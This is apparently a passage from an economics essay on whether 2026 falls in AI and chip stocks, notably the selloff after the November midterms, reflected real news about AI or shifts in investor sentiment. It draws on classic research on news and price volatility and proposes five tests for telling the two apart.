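The largest fall of the year came after the US midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow the building of data centres, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

Share prices first rose. On Wednesday the Dow gained 3% and the S&P 500 gained 1.6%. On Thursday 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest daily loss since April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, while the VIX, which measures how much movement investors expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

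Most reports attributed the swing to fear of limits on data centres. Such limits would slow the growth of AI, so this was news about the pace of adoption rather than a technical advance. The explanation fits Wednesday's prices well. The power producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 13%, while some of the large technology companies that pay for data centres rose. Investors reacted similarly after Amodei's essay in September.

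Thursday's prices fit this explanation less well. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet all fell by between 2% and 4%. CoreWeave, which a halt to building would hurt directly, lost 9.8%, only a little over half of AMD's loss, although CoreWeave had also been under pressure on Wednesday. The ballot measure results were no longer new by Thursday. But the governor-elect of Texas said that day that the state would pass laws to protect communities from more data centres, which might explain some of the delay.

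Nvidia's abnormal loss was also larger on Wednesday than on Thursday. With the b of 1.93 used in earlier sections, the S&P 500's 4.4% fall on Thursday predicts an 8.5% fall in Nvidia, so Nvidia's abnormal return that day was only about −0.8%. On Wednesday the market's rise predicted a gain of about 3.1%, but Nvidia fell 3.2%, an abnormal return of −6.3%. The calculation doesn't prove that the election had no effect on Nvidia on Thursday, because bad news about AI also lowers the index used as the benchmark.

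Other influences probably made Thursday's fall larger. Arm and Qualcomm each fell about 11% after weak results in the technology industry. Reuters' *Wall Street stocks in relief rally after heavy AI-related selloff* (2026) mentions margin calls, demands that investors who borrowed to buy shares put up more money or sell. Investors had also worried for weeks about the cost of borrowing for data centres. But the ten-year government bond yield fell that day, from 4.90% to 4.84%, so a new rise in borrowing costs can't be the reason shares fell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) rightly said that the coverage had not established that the election was the only cause.

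By the following Wednesday the S&P 500 was 2.6% below its record, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). That puts it at about 7,620, so it had recovered roughly four fifths of Thursday's loss.

The table compares these falls in chip shares with those that followed progress news. The figures for 23 June and 5 November were taken during the trading day, and the 23 June figure is for a fund rather than the semiconductor index.

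| Date | Change in chip shares | News or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | −9.2% | DeepSeek R1 |
| 23 June 2026 | −7.1% | No clear cause |
| 1 and 2 July 2026 | −11.4% | Rotation into other shares |
| 16 and 17 July 2026 | −5.8% | Kimi K3 |
| 14 September 2026 | −5.9% | Amodei's call for a slowdown |
| 7 to 16 October 2026 | −15.7% | Fears that the AI boom could not last |
| 5 November 2026 | About −10% | Limits on data centres |

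### What economists know about news and price moves

Large moves without matching news are an old puzzle. Robert Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to Be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, worked out what US shares would have been worth in each year since 1871 to someone who knew all future dividends. Call that value p\* and the actual price p. If p is a good forecast of p\*, then

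p\* = p + u

where u is the forecast error. A good forecast already uses everything known at the time, so the error can't be related to it. The variance of p\* is then the variance of p plus the variance of u, and prices should vary less than p\* does. Shiller found the opposite. After removing the long-run trend, the standard deviation was about 50 index points for actual prices and 9 for p\*.

Marsh and Merton replied in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices* (1986) that company managers deliberately keep dividends smooth, so a steady history of dividends may hide a lot of uncertainty about what companies are worth. Shiller's calculation also used a constant discount rate, but John Cochrane, in *Discount Rates* (2011), attributes nearly all the variation in the market's price relative to dividends to changes in the return that investors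 want.

Cochrane's result matters for AI shares because their prices are very sensitive to the return investors require. Investors may require a higher return because their mood has changed, or for a sensible reason such as having less money to risk. In either case, prices can fall sharply without any news about AI.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variation in US stock market returns with economic news. They also listed 49 major political and military events between 1941 and 1987, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. The market moved up or down by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. So important news moves prices, but usually by less than one might expect.

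Then they looked up what the press had said about each of the 50 largest daily moves since the Second World War. On most of those days, the news that reporters cited was not especially important. For the crash of 19 October 1987, when the market lost about 20%, they cited worry about the dollar and the trade deficit. Bradford Cornell's *What Moves Stock Prices: Another Look* (2013) repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012 and found the same puzzle.

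With better ways of identifying news, researchers have since been able to explain more of the variation in single companies' share prices. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Information, Trading, and Volatility*, used software to pick out stories about things that affect a company's value, such as earnings or takeovers. Such news accounted for about half of the company-specific variation in share prices overnight, when many companies publish their results, but only about 12% during trading hours. News explains moves like Nvidia's gain in August well, but explains moves like the July fall in chip shares poorly.

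### Why the next day's explanation is weak evidence

For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), Baker, Bloom and colleagues had people read next-day newspaper articles about more than 6,000 large daily stock market moves in 16 countries and record what cause each article named and how clearly. Markets were calmer after moves with a clear cause than after moves without one. Reporters' explanations therefore contain some information, at least about whether a cause is easy to see.

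Reporters know which way prices went before they choose a cause, and on most days they have several to choose from. On the Wednesday after the November elections, reporters attributed the Dow's best day after a midterm election in 44 years to the Democratic victories, because a divided government might mean steadier policy. On Thursday, they attributed the S&P 500's worst day since April 2025 to the same victories. Since the same explanation was given for both a rise and a fall, there is little reason to believe either account.

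The more often AI stories come out, the less finding one on the day of a fall shows that AI news caused it. Suppose an observer puts the chance that AI news caused a certain fall at 50%, and that if it did, a reporter would certainly find the story. If a suitable AI story comes out on 90% of days anyway, finding one raises the probability only to 53%. If such stories came out on 10% of days, finding one would raise it to 91%. Given the number of releases, warnings and spending plans in 2026, the 90% figure is closer to the truth.

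News coverage also follows prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) studied Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. News articles were about a third more likely than usual to cite the odds on a question in the three days after those odds had moved by at least five points. The researchers suggest that this may not hold for technology questions, because reporters cover product announcements directly. Still, a story about AI risk is more likely to reach the front page after Nvidia's shares fall sharply, and the story can then look like the cause of the fall.

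A cause isn't much more certain when several articles name it, because reporters read each other and call the same analysts. When reporters disagree, as they did about tariffs and the Citrini scenario, it is a useful warning that the cause is uncertain.

### Five tests

Prices can be better evidence of what caused a swing than the next day's articles. Five tests help distinguish progress news from sentiment, but each can mislead when used alone.

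1. **Timing to the hour.** A price that starts to move within minutes of an announcement, as security shares did when Anthropic released Claude Code Security, probably moved because of it. A fall that began before the announcement needs another explanation. The test is less useful when the news spreads slowly, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. Quick selling also shows only what set investors off, not whether they were right to sell so much.

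2. **Winners and losers in the predicted pattern.** The split between chip sellers and chip buyers after Amodei's essay is an example. The researcher must write down the prediction before looking at prices, because almost any pattern seems to make sense afterwards. The Citrini scenario exposes a limit of this test. Payment and delivery shares fell much as one would expect from the memo, although it contained no news. The pattern can identify the story that investors were trading on, but not whether the story was new or true.

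3. **Larger moves for larger surprises.** A release that greatly exceeds expectations should move prices more than one that slightly exceeds them. Changes in Metaculus forecasts are a rough measure of surprise. The amount of news coverage is a worse one, because coverage grows when prices move.

4. **Comparison with placebo dates.** The 5.9% fall in chip shares after Amodei's essay looks less remarkable beside other days. They fell by more on 23 June, 1 July and 5 November, so at least three of the roughly 95 other trading days between late June and early November had a larger fall. That is about 3% of days, and the true share may be higher because only well-known falls are in the count.

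5. **Whether the move lasts.** New information should change a price for good, until other information arrives. A mood passes, so a fall that came from sentiment should tend to reverse.

*ASRI* (2026), a study of risk in cryptocurrency markets, shows why the fourth test is useful. It measured how far an index of risk rose around four crises. For the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, a simple test gave a t-statistic of 26.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence. That test treats each day as a separate observation, but the index is usually close to its value the day before. Allowing for this reduced the t-statistic to 3.9. None of the four crises stood out when compared with placebo dates, and the study treats the result as inconclusive.

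### Why a reversal doesn't prove sentiment

Commentators use the fifth test most, usually by pointing out that a share soon recovered. The test can mislead, because later events can reverse a price move that real news caused. Nvidia, for example, was worth about $5.05 trillion before its sales forecast in August and $5.49 trillion after it. By 14 September, eleven trading days later, it was worth $5.08 trillion, so more than nine tenths of the gain had gone. The forecast was real news, but other things had happened since, including the start of the argument about slowing AI down.

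Ordinary daily moves can erase a large gain even without important news. With a daily standard deviation of 3%, Nvidia's return over 20 trading days has a standard deviation of about 13.4%. After a justified gain of 8.7%, the price would therefore be below its level before the gain 20 trading days later about one time in four, by chance.

A researcher can measure reversals with a simple equation:

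later return = c × first move + unexplained part

The value of c should be close to 0 if the first move was all information, and close to −1 if it was all sentiment and the mood has fully passed. For a single first move of 8.7%, with the later return measured over 20 days, the standard error of c is 13.4/8.7, or about 1.5, which is too large to distinguish 0 from −1. Twenty-five similar events would reduce the standard error to about 0.3, enough to tell them apart.

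Share prices also reverse when a feared risk doesn't materialise. After the November elections, investors had to guess how many states would restrict data centres and whether Congress could do so over a president's veto. If they raised the probability of severe limits on Thursday and lowered it as politicians explained their plans, both changes could have been reasonable. When real news justifies a fall, forced selling can temporarily deepen it, so part of the loss later reverses.

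A lasting price move doesn't prove that investors learned something, because moods can also last for months or years. The semiconductor index gained more than 80% in the first half of 2026, but that rise alone doesn't show whether investors had discovered how valuable chips would be or had just become more excited about them.
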